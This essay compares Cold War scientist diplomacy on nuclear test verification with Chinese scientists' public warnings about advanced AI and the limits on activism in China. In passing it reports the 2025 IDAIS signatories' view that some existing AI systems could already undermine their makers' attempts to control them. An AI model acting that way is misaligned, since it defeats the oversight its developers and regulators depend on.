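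Velikhov needed government approval to sign the agreement, although he had told the Copenhagen conference, "We do not need anyone's permission". Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, recall that he sought it over a weekend before signing. By 28 May he had approval for at least the basic idea, and he signed for the Academy that day. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, adds that the military strongly opposed the experiment. To satisfy the military, the agreement required the Americans to switch off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed.

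The CPSU Central Committee formally authorised the project six weeks after the signing. Its *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated 9 July, accepted a memorandum from six senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers. It put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and required foreign specialists to come through the Academy. It also instructed the party's propaganda department to arrange a *Pravda* interview with Velikhov and a television report from one of the stations. American seismologists began setting up the first station that same day. Velikhov told reporters that month that the authorities had agreed to let Soviet scientists work with the Americans "independently", according to Papers Past's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. This overstated the scientists' independence, since the Central Committee had appointed him to lead the work. But he had signed before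 its formal decision, which a scientist without powerful friends would hardly have dared to do.

By the end of August the teams had three stations running about 200 kilometres from the test site. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) reported that, in the early results, high-frequency waves seemed to travel efficiently through the rock. This supported a model in which 40 stations, 25 inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on all but very small tests.

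The measurements were also relevant to an American accusation that the Soviet Union had broken a treaty limiting tests to 150 kilotons. Seismic waves lose less energy beneath Semipalatinsk than beneath Nevada, so from far away a Soviet explosion looks bigger than an American one of the same size. Cochran's preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

But by his talk in April 1987, the stations had not recorded any Soviet nuclear tests. There were no tests until Gorbachev ended the moratorium that February, and from then on a military official flew in before each one to seal the instruments. Delays in restarting them kept the stations out of action about half the time. Cochran replied that the stations were meant to show how to detect secret tests, and that the NRDC now got advance notice of the others. This is a fair defence of the technology, but it is weaker evidence that Moscow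 would accept permanent monitoring, since the Soviet military still decided when the Americans could record.

The Reagan administration also created obstacles. It limited Soviet seismologists' visits to seven days unless they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the measuring method it preferred. Cochran complained that American scientists were freer to do research in the Soviet Union than their Soviet colleagues were in the United States.

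The project's clearest political effect was in Washington. On 8 August 1986, Representative Edward Markey showed the House its first seismogram. The House then voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union kept to its moratorium, though the Senate did not pass a halt for another six years.

Velikhov's influence had limits even under Gorbachev. In February 1987 he suggested inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a secret laser site that the Pentagon had portrayed as a threat to satellites. Central Committee staff objected that visitors would see how old the equipment was, and within a week the committee refused. Velikhov took a group there in July 1989. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had worked with him since 1983, called the lasers "sort of a relic".

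### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the fullest case that international networks of scientists and campaigners influenced Soviet policy. In *Unarmed forces* (1999), he used Russian archives and interviews to study policy on nuclear tests, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Yeltsin. He concluded that these networks were at times crucial in steering Soviet leaders towards moderate responses, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

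On this account, access to a receptive leader mattered more than freedom to campaign. Few people can reach the leader of a centralised state, but a leader they convince can push a policy through. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) found that after 1989 the networks became freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them carried out. If that is right, a country does not always become easier to influence as it becomes more open.

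The main objection is that Gorbachev would have changed course anyway. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev's economic reforms required cheaper defence and calmer relations with the West, so he and his allies promoted military ideas that suited those reforms. The army had also lost much of its political power. According to *New political thinking reassessed* (1993), the relatively few theoretical studies of Gorbachev's ideas similarly tended to assume that a new official ideology was replacing the old one to justify policy changes the economy had forced on him.

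The timing favours this objection. Velikhov's committee already had many of the same people and contacts in 1983 and 1984, but no American seismologist set up a station in Kazakhstan until Gorbachev was in power. Still, a weak economy better explains Gorbachev's wish to spend less on weapons than his decision to let foreigners put instruments near a test site. In *The End of the Cold War*, a favourable review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) argues that the test moratorium did not come from the defence or foreign ministries. Abrams was a founder of IPPNW, so he was partly judging his own work. Most plausibly, the scientists needed Gorbachev but affected how he pursued restraint, especially where the obstacle was technical.

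Another objection is that the scientists served propaganda, and the order to the propaganda department shows that the party meant to use them that way. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times, in *2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives besides science, but he thought the experiments were worth doing. He was probably right about both. The party got its publicity, but it also had to let Americans work in an area that its own military wanted closed.

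### Sakharov and the letter of 1973

Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. In 1973 he warned that if détente did not also open up Soviet society, a disarmed world would face a powerful state that could hide everything. A Chronicle of Current Events' *About Sakharov, Dec ’73* (2016) reports that Soviet newspapers responded by reprinting attacks on him by foreign communists, then publishing a letter in which 40 members of the Academy of Sciences condemned him.

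When Sakharov won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, the authorities barred him from going to Oslo. In a note in the Bukovsky Archive's *Discrediting Sakharov* (2016), the KGB recommended another letter from leading scientists and a newspaper sketch portraying the prize money as a handout from Western reactionaries. On 22 January 1980, after he had denounced the invasion of Afghanistan, police stopped the Academy car taking him to work. Officials read him a decree and exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreign journalists.

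Western scientists had to decide whether to go on meeting Sakharov's colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) backed a campaign to snub Soviet delegations but exempted talks on war and peace, such as Pugwash, reasoning that these exchanges mattered more as the Cold War got worse. This left FAS free to defend Sakharov and still work with Velikhov three years later.

The same conflict arose when IPPNW won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize. The Norwegian Nobel Committee (1985) gave particular weight to the movement's joint Soviet and American origins, but critics thought those origins discredited the movement. The *Wall Street Journal* called the award a fraud, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl of West Germany asked the committee to withdraw it. At a press conference in Oslo, reporters harangued Chazov for having signed a 1973 letter attacking Sakharov. TIME, which reported the charge, did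 not identify the letter, so it may not have been the one from the 40 academicians. Then a Soviet television journalist collapsed with a cardiac arrest, and Lown, Chazov and other doctors helped save his life.

Lown had told the reporters that if the doctors had to settle every other issue first, they would never discuss nuclear war. That is a good reason for working with Chazov, but it doesn't excuse the letter. Sakharov was still in Gorky when Chazov collected his prize in Oslo. A signature on such a letter is poor evidence of what a Soviet scientist privately thought, but it does show what the state could expect from people it allowed to travel.

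Sakharov got a hearing only when the leadership let him return to Moscow, in time for an international forum that Velikhov organised in February 1987. There he urged the Soviet Union to stop insisting on American compliance with the ABM Treaty as a condition for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Velikhov and his colleague Roald Sagdeev had already made the same case to Gorbachev. The 2025 tribute to Velikhov, which Sagdeev co-wrote, credits Sakharov's public argument with helping to persuade the Politburo. If so, an independent scientist helped bring about a change that the insiders' advice had not achieved alone.

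### What foreigners could tell before 1985

An American judging these three men in 1984, by the five tests, would have seen roughly this:

| Test | Velikhov | Chazov | Sakharov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No, a senior state post | No, a senior state post | Yes |
| Criticism of own government | None in public | None in public | Open and repeated |
| Visibility abroad | High | High | High, though exile cut him off from reporters |
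| Personal loss or risk | Hard to judge | Some risk to his career | Years of exile |
| Access to decision-makers | Good | Good, partly through his patients | None |

The insiders' technical arguments were useful whatever their motives. American physicists could check Velikhov's case against space weapons themselves. They could also learn which arguments Soviet experts took seriously and who could pass a message to the leadership.

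Campaigners could not tell whether Velikhov or Chazov disagreed with Soviet policy. When Velikhov attacked American space weapons in the *Washington Post*, he took a position that any Soviet official would have taken, so the article was hardly better evidence of Soviet intentions than an official peace statement. His committee's advice against a Soviet shield was more revealing, but it was meant for his own government. His visits to Washington also gave little reason to expect that Moscow, which had refused inspections for more than twenty years, would soon admit foreign seismologists. A campaigner facing hecklers in 1984 could answer them much better by citing Sakharov than by citing Velikhov. But Velikhov was the one the FAS leaders had got to know in Moscow, and he could get them into Kazakhstan once Gorbachev was willing.

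## What citizens and professionals in China can organise

A Chinese citizen who wanted to campaign for slower AI development would formally have more options than the Trust Group had in Moscow. She could try to register an association or apply to hold a march, but the offices that could refuse her all answer to the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs).

### Permission to organise

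Article 35 of China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, assembly, association and demonstration. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026), written for officials who decide asylum claims, says the authorities restrict all of these in practice.

A membership association normally needs at least 50 members and a sponsor, usually a government department, that agrees to supervise it. The registration office can also refuse if a similar association already exists in the area. A group that wanted slower AI would probably have to look for a sponsor among the science and industry authorities. Few officials there would agree, because they are responsible for speeding AI up. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) notes that a 2017 government plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

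China has hundreds of thousands of registered non-governmental organisations, but according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026*, many are effectively government-sponsored and mainly provide services. Government pressure has closed nearly all the prominent organisations that campaigned on policy, even in fields that used to be less sensitive.

A law in force since January 2017 puts foreign organisations under police supervision. A foreign group must either find an official Chinese sponsor and register, or work with a Chinese partner and file each temporary project. Chinese groups may not take money from a foreign group that has done neither. According to the Home Office note, staff of the few remaining independent groups risk detention, particularly if they work with foreigners. Western campaigners who visited independent activists in China, as END's members did in Eastern Europe,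 could put their hosts in serious danger.

Under a 1989 law, the organisers of a march must apply to the police in advance and give their names. They may not organise one in a city where they do not live, which makes it almost impossible to hold a national demonstration legally. Freedom House reports that protesters seldom get approval and that the state can prosecute even one person holding a placard.

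People protest anyway, mostly about local problems. Freedom House's monitoring project, which the Home Office note cites, recorded 1,086 group demonstrations against authority between October 2023 and October 2025. The authorities responded to 449 of them with some form of repression, most often monitoring. The project classed 249 as protests against local government and only one as a protest against central government. Outsiders surely miss many protests, but gaps in the data alone cannot explain such a large difference. The difference matters for AI because Beijing sets the policy of rapid development. Residents could present their objections to a noisy data centre as a local grievance, but a call for a national slowdown would be a challenge to central government.

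### What the censors remove

The best-known evidence on Chinese censorship suggests that organising is more dangerous than complaining. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded posts before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly whether they were still online. About 13% of the posts disappeared.

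The researchers found 87 bursts, or sudden jumps in the number of posts on a topic, and identified the event behind each one. They compared the share of posts that censors deleted during a burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. When the event involved protest or could cause it, the share was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst. It was 1 point lower for news about government policy and 4 points lower for other news.

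Censors removed posts about protests whether the posts supported or criticised the state. They also removed posts on a local website in Wenzhou that praised Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported. The researchers think his record of organising people was the reason. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, censors deleted false rumours that iodine in salt protected against radiation. The rumours were not political, but they had sent crowds to the shops.

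The study could not detect posts that websites had blocked before publication, or posts that people were too frightened to write. To deal with the first problem, the same researchers ran an experiment, described in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014). They opened accounts on 100 websites, submitted posts and watched what happened to them. The results supported the earlier finding. Posts that criticised top leaders generally survived, as did posts about collective action that took place only online.

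Later researchers have questioned how tolerant the censors were. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, found that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official consultations, when the state was asking for criticism. They recommend a more cautious version of the original claim. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) cites two other studies in which a negative tone was the strongest predictor of censorship. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, used leaked documents from a social media company to study which users it reported to the government. They concluded that the state often cares less about what a post says than about who wrote it, and tries above all to limit influential people outside the party.

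Controls have also tightened since 2011. Critical posts are now likely to be removed, according to the Home Office note, and Freedom House reports that people have lost their jobs or gone to prison for such posts. Wang reports that censors have removed articles about whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world, and about the risk that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Neither subject seems likely to start a protest. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned that a planned national digital identity system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

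The 2013 finding still describes what the censors fear most, but it no longer shows what they will tolerate. Complaints about AI scams and lost jobs still appear online. A well-known professor who called for a halt to frontier AI would take a much bigger risk than an unknown user who did the same, and either would risk more by inviting readers to a meeting.

### A uranium plant, gene-edited babies and long hours

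Chinese citizens have sometimes won campaigns about technology and work. In July 2013 the authorities in Jiangmen, a city in southern China, opened a ten-day consultation on a 37 billion yuan (about $6 billion) plant to process uranium for nuclear power stations. Calls to oppose the plant spread online, and on 12 July hundreds of people marched to the city government's offices. The next day the local government cancelled the project.

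This is the most encouraging precedent for an AI campaign, because ordinary people stopped a project that powerful state companies wanted. But they objected to the plant's location, so local officials could give way without questioning China's nuclear programme, which went on growing. The protesters had no formal organisation, which made it harder to arrest a leader but also meant that no group remained to keep campaigning after the plant was cancelled. People don't live next to a frontier AI model as they do a plant, and cancelling a data centre in one city might only move it to another.

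The second case began in November 2018, when the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. Within a day, 122 Chinese scientists had signed an open letter, posted on the social network Weibo, that called the experiment crazy and urged the authorities to investigate and regulate such work. The government soon ordered an investigation. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and an amendment to the criminal law made it an offence from 2021 to implant gene-edited human embryos.

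The letter shows that Chinese scientists can publicly demand limits on a technology, quickly and in large numbers. The Soviet academicians who condemned Sakharov, by contrast, had done what the state wanted. But the Chinese signatories condemned one researcher, who had embarrassed the government and whom scientists abroad also condemned. Once the state had punished him and changed the law, they had no reason to form a lasting group. Scientists who called for a slowdown in AI would be opposing a national priority and many of their colleagues and employers.

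The campaign against "996" came closest to a national movement. The number means working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, which was common at Chinese technology companies. In March 2019 programmers started a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, an American site for sharing code. The name was a joke that such hours would put them in intensive care. They listed companies with long hours and wrote a software licence barring firms that broke labour law from using their code. More than 200,000 users marked the page as a favourite within weeks.

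Several Chinese companies, including Tencent and Alibaba, then blocked the page in their web browsers. A campaign that existed only online should have been fairly safe, according to the pattern King and his colleagues had found in 2014. Controls may have tightened by 2019, or the companies may have been protecting themselves, since some were on the list. The page stayed up because it was on a foreign site that Chinese programmers needed for their work.

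The programmers could not turn this support into an organisation. China's only legal trade union body is under government control, and the authorities quickly shut down attempts to start another. In August 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry declared 996 schedules illegal. The state had adopted the campaigners' demand without giving them a part in the decision. Many companies still expected long hours, and the programmers had no union to enforce the ruling.

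The 996 campaign is the most useful precedent for organising around AI, because its supporters were the kind of people who build the models. But they wanted shorter hours for themselves, which they were already entitled to by law. An engineer who asked for a slowdown in AI development would have no such law to cite, and might put her own job at risk.

### Organisations that work on AI safety

China has organisations that work on the dangers of advanced AI, but they do research and give advice instead of campaigning. One of the best known is Concordia AI, which Brian Tse founded in Beijing in 2020. It describes itself as a social enterprise, meaning a business with a public purpose. Chinese national law has no separate legal form for such businesses. Concordia AI publishes reports on AI safety in China, advises companies and helps Chinese and foreign experts meet. In *The State of AI Safety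 in China*, a Carnegie Council interview with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, Ng challenged the view that China does not care about the risks of frontier AI.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which tests AI models and studies how to govern them, is closer to the state. It opened in 2024 with support from the city government, and its head, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Carnegie Endowment (2023) names Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance among the bodies that feed ideas into Chinese regulation. Tsinghua is a state university, and the party controls who is appointed to top university posts.

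Experts in these organisations can influence policy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Chinese academics as main channels for policy ideas, often as advisers to party leaders. They can also discuss catastrophic risks openly because the government uses much of the same language. Tom Abram, in an interview with the Swedish institute ISDP (2026), sees growing concern among Chinese experts and officials about keeping AI "safe, controllable, and trustworthy". He adds that the state regulates AI primarily to preserve social stability and the party's control over information, so official support for "AI safety" does not imply support for slower development.

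None of these organisations is known for petitions, demonstrations or public attacks on China's AI policy. Their staff may privately want much stronger limits, just as the Trust Group's members may have wanted more than they publicly asked for. Concordia AI is the hardest to classify because it is private and could count as independent of the state. But it has good reason to avoid public confrontation, since the authorities could end its work in China at any time.

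### What exactly is missing

Wang, a human rights researcher, calls organised pushback against AI "largely absent" in China. In the United States, she writes, digital rights groups, unions, environmentalists and parents are challenging AI companies, sometimes in court. She attributes the difference mainly to the party-state's suppression of independent organisations and human rights lawyers since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012. Wang relies on examples rather than a systematic count, but her explanation fits Freedom House's description of advocacy groups being closed.

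English-language news coverage of the pause debate does not appear to mention any group in mainland China that publicly campaigns for a pause. One could still exist, since foreign reporters could easily miss a few people in a private chat, and censors might remove a public appeal before anyone abroad saw it. The safest claim is that China has no known independent group publicly urging its own government or companies to slow down.

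This is compatible with considerable worry about AI and some success in getting the state to act. Wang describes a recent court ruling that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had taken his job. People in China discussed the case widely because it concerned one employer and let the state present itself as the worker's protector.

### Compared with Moscow in 1982

In some ways a Chinese critic of AI would be better off than the founders of the Trust Group were. The Soviet state employed almost everyone in Moscow, so a scientist who lost her post had few places to go. A Chinese researcher in the same position could join a private company or start one. But working in business offers limited protection. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators in 2020. An AI company also has little reason to protect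 an employee who wants it to slow down.

Unlike the refuseniks in the Trust Group, most Chinese scientists can also travel abroad to study and meet foreign colleagues. But Freedom House reports that public employees, who include most university researchers, face increasingly strict controls on leaving the country. The authorities also barred executives of the AI company Manus from travelling during a government investigation of its sale to Meta. Still, a Chinese expert can explain a danger to foreigners in far more detail than Batovrin could, as long as she does not campaign about it.

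A Chinese group would find it much harder to start without the police noticing. About 75% of apps developed in China require users to register under their real names, according to Open Technology Fund's *Blocked by Numbers* (2024), and telecommunications companies must scan the faces of new mobile phone users. Qin, Stromberg and Wu found that Weibo posts could be used to predict protests and strikes a day before they happened. AI makes this surveillance cheaper. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's finding that people linked to Chinese security bodies had used its Claude models to target organisers of Tiananmen Square commemorations.

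The KGB had to search flats to get the Trust Group's list of signatories. If a Chinese group collected signatures through a messaging app, the police could have the names before the group announced itself.

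## What Chinese scientists have said about the dangers of AI

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have signed public warnings about AI under their own names and job titles, although a Chinese citizen who collected signatures against AI development would be taking a serious risk. Most of these scientists work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which announced the latest warning on its website. They are establishment scientists, as Velikhov was in Moscow. Unlike Velikhov before 1985, they have signed demands that would restrict their own country's laboratories as well as American ones.

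### Five people and their posts

Singer and colleagues report that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Andrew Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and of an institute whose undergraduate class has supplied founders and staff to many Chinese AI companies. Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter.

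Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zeng Yi, the head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction.

Xue Lan runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a rule that AI must always stay under human control. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister rather than a scientist, now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks on AI with American think tanks.

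These posts give scientists access to meetings that no independent group could get. In July 2025 Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and one of the Politburo's 24 members. The official summary did not name the risks they discussed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that month's events, says Hinton probably raised loss of control, since his public speeches that week were almost entirely about it.

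The same posts limit what their holders can say. Universities keep their research priorities in line with national goals, and Xue would be of little use as an adviser if the State Council stopped listening to him. A dean can warn that AI in general is dangerous without losing the post, but attacking the government's own AI plans would put both the post and access to the government at risk.

### Eight public warnings

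In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Zeng signed it, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at everything.

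The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed that May. Its single sentence placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported more than 370 signatories at launch. The statement made no demands, so it was much easier to sign than the pause letter.

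More detailed proposals came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao and Zhang founded in October 2023 with two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At the first meeting, near Oxford, the participants warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also called for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed agreed red lines, and for developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 people, four of them from Chinese institutions.

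In Beijing in March 2024 the group spelled out the red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about these abilities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also proposes giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit finds that their domestic rules meet the standard. Fu Ying and a dozen others from Chinese institutions were bold to sign it, because foreigners would then judge Chinese regulation.

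The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research group FAR.AI, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". FAR.AI's founder was among the signatories, and officials are usually polite to famous guests, so the account is weak evidence of what the officials thought.

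The Venice meeting of September 2024 produced the most ambitious plan. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed that developers prove their most capable systems safe before releasing them, and that states could require independent experts to approve that proof before any further training. It also proposed a longer-term international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. Its call for research into ways for states to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs, is most relevant to the adversary objection, because governments that can check a rival's claims do not need to take them on trust.

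The statement the group signed in Shanghai in July 2025 mostly repeated earlier demands, but new evidence had led the signatories to think that some existing systems could already undermine their makers' attempts to control them, and tended to do so. Zeng's name is not on the Shanghai list, though this probably means little, since he publicly supported the separate Global Call for AI Red Lines that year. Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Z.ai, is listed among the call's *Individual Signatories*.

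The strongest demand came in October 2025, in a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it (Future of Life Institute, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*). Yao signed it, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), signed too. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), which compares eight leading AI companies, lists him as the only company head who signed and shows no signatories from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

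In April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London and produced a declaration mainly about a different danger, that terrorists, criminals and lone individuals might use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens. The full text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected people with very few resources to acquire some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of AI hacking ability that would trigger testing and delayed release, and to put those levels in a legal compact because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. Loss of control appears only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

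The table shows the Chinese names on the published lists. The names for the pause letter, the superintelligence statement and the London declaration come from accounts by MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, Asia Business Daily and Tsinghua, so other Chinese scientists may have signed those three.

| Date | Warning | Signatories from Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Zeng |
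| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua, Brian Tse, and staff at SenseTime and ByteDance, among others |
| October 2023 | IDAIS, Oxford | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, and Zhang HongJiang of the Beijing Academy of AI |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue, Fu and eight others, including Zhang Peng and ByteDance's head of research |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Yao, Zeng, Xue, Fu and seven others, including Tang Jie |
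| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu and eleven others, including two from a state telecommunications institute |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Peng |
| April 2026 | IDAIS, London | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

The Venice entry has one loose end. Zhang Ya-Qin helped convene that meeting, but IDAIS's records disagree on whether he signed.

The demands became more specific up to Venice and were strongest in the proposed ban on superintelligence, which only three of these people are known to have signed. The London statement was narrower and warned about terrorists. The group may have chosen that subject partly because it is easy for governments to accept, since it accuses none of them, though the signatories also pointed to systems that could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

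Still, the London demand for delays could be expensive for Chinese companies. The signatories thought delays especially important for open-weight models, because anyone can download the files and the developer cannot recall them after release. Many of the leading developers of such models are Chinese. In February 2025 Fu Ying had defended open models against Bengio, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. Bengio thinks publishing very powerful open models could lead to catastrophe. Yao and Zhang later signed a declaration closer to his position than to hers.

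### What they said at home

Foreign organisations drafted several of these statements, so it matters what Chinese scientists say to Chinese audiences. Yao made his remark about being eliminated at a conference in Shanghai. At the same conference a year later, Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also argued fairly directly against racing, saying that countries or companies that deployed AI faster might gain a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

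Zeng went further in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator for *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper. China Daily published English excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026), with an editor's note that mentions the proposed ban. Zeng argued that safety must come first and that developers should not lower safeguards for fear of making a model less capable. He said that today's usual method of teaching AI human values, which relies on people rating its answers, would probably fail with superintelligence. He wanted countries with advanced AI to take more responsibility for preventing reckless development, and concluded that it was "better to slow down a bit" than to risk something irreversible.

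This is the closest any of the five came, in a state newspaper, to asking for a slowdown. But he was talking about superintelligence. He thought developers could manage the models Chinese companies sell today by continually testing and upgrading them. He also praised China's proposals for governing AI and said they deserved to be adopted worldwide. A reader could agree with all of this and still think Chinese companies need not change anything this year.

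A report from Fudan University in Shanghai takes the danger just as seriously but reaches a different conclusion. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence), cite both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. They call the risk existential, by which they mostly mean that superintelligence would transform human life rather than end it. They propose "intelligent contracts" between people and machines, under which software would watch for ethical conflicts, suspend them and leave people to decide. None of the report's seven key points concerns the speed of development, and the last assumes that people will share a future society with machines. The report also warns that states that make an agreement out of necessity may leave it once they are strong enough, a warning that applies to any treaty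 on AI.

The state was willing to publish Zeng even though censors have removed much milder articles, including some about AI lowering the quality of creative work. Editors evidently consider superintelligence an acceptable subject, at least when the speaker treats it as a problem for all humanity and credits the government with good intentions. The leadership may not agree with him. *China Daily* added that the views were not necessarily its own, and as an English-language paper it has reason to impress foreign readers. But Chinese scientists who want to raise the danger with colleagues can now cite an interview by a *People's Daily* writer, which makes the subject safer for them to discuss.

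### How CnAISDA came about

The speakers' most visible achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that other governments have set up to study and reduce the risks of advanced AI. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews to explain how it began.

A few Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s, but the government's early AI rules dealt mainly with politically unwelcome content. Britain then invited China to the November 2023 summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park. The British and American governments announced the first two safety institutes there, and Chinese experts began to want one too. In June 2024 Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". The next month the party's Central Committee adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, but did not specify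 which dangers it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute.

CnAISDA launched in Paris in February 2025. MIRI dates the launch to June, when Singer and colleagues published their account. It brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose between the rivals. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua.

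CnAISDA gives foreign safety institutes a counterpart to talk to, and it gives Yao, Xue and Zeng a formal platform for advising their government. In July 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, confirmed that CnAISDA had government support. That month CnAISDA ran a three-hour session on safety at the Shanghai conference, the first main session there to deal explicitly with the subject.

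CnAISDA has no power over companies. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it appeared to have no staff, budget or research teams of its own, while Britain's institute had over 100 staff and £50 million a year. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese name.

The safety commitments that Chinese companies updated at the Shanghai session show how little the association can require. All the commitments were voluntary, and twenty-two companies had signed by then. In the update, the companies added a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but did not define those risks, and they removed the earlier references to particular technologies, such as AI agents.

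### Real concern, or concern that costs nothing

MIRI's memo collects quotations that suggest China would cooperate on restraint. Its best evidence comes from China's top leaders. In July 2026 Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Politburo had used very similar language in April 2025, after the session that Zheng briefed. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. The dates fit, since these scientists were warning about loss of control long before Xi did. Officials could also have picked up the idea from foreign governments or from watching the technology.

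The memo quotes only encouraging remarks, an obvious weakness given that MIRI wants a treaty and therefore has a reason to look for willing partners. It also gives no example of a Chinese laboratory that delayed or dropped a model because of those remarks.

A sceptic would answer that the state allows these warnings because they do it little harm. They make China look responsible, and they are addressed to every country. A ban on superintelligence would also constrain the leading country most, just as the Stockholm appeal of 1950 would have constrained the United States more than the Soviet Union. This makes Zhang Peng's signature less surprising, because a company behind its American rivals has less to lose from a ban. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backs CnAISDA mainly to gain a part in international discussions, while its immediate priority is growth.

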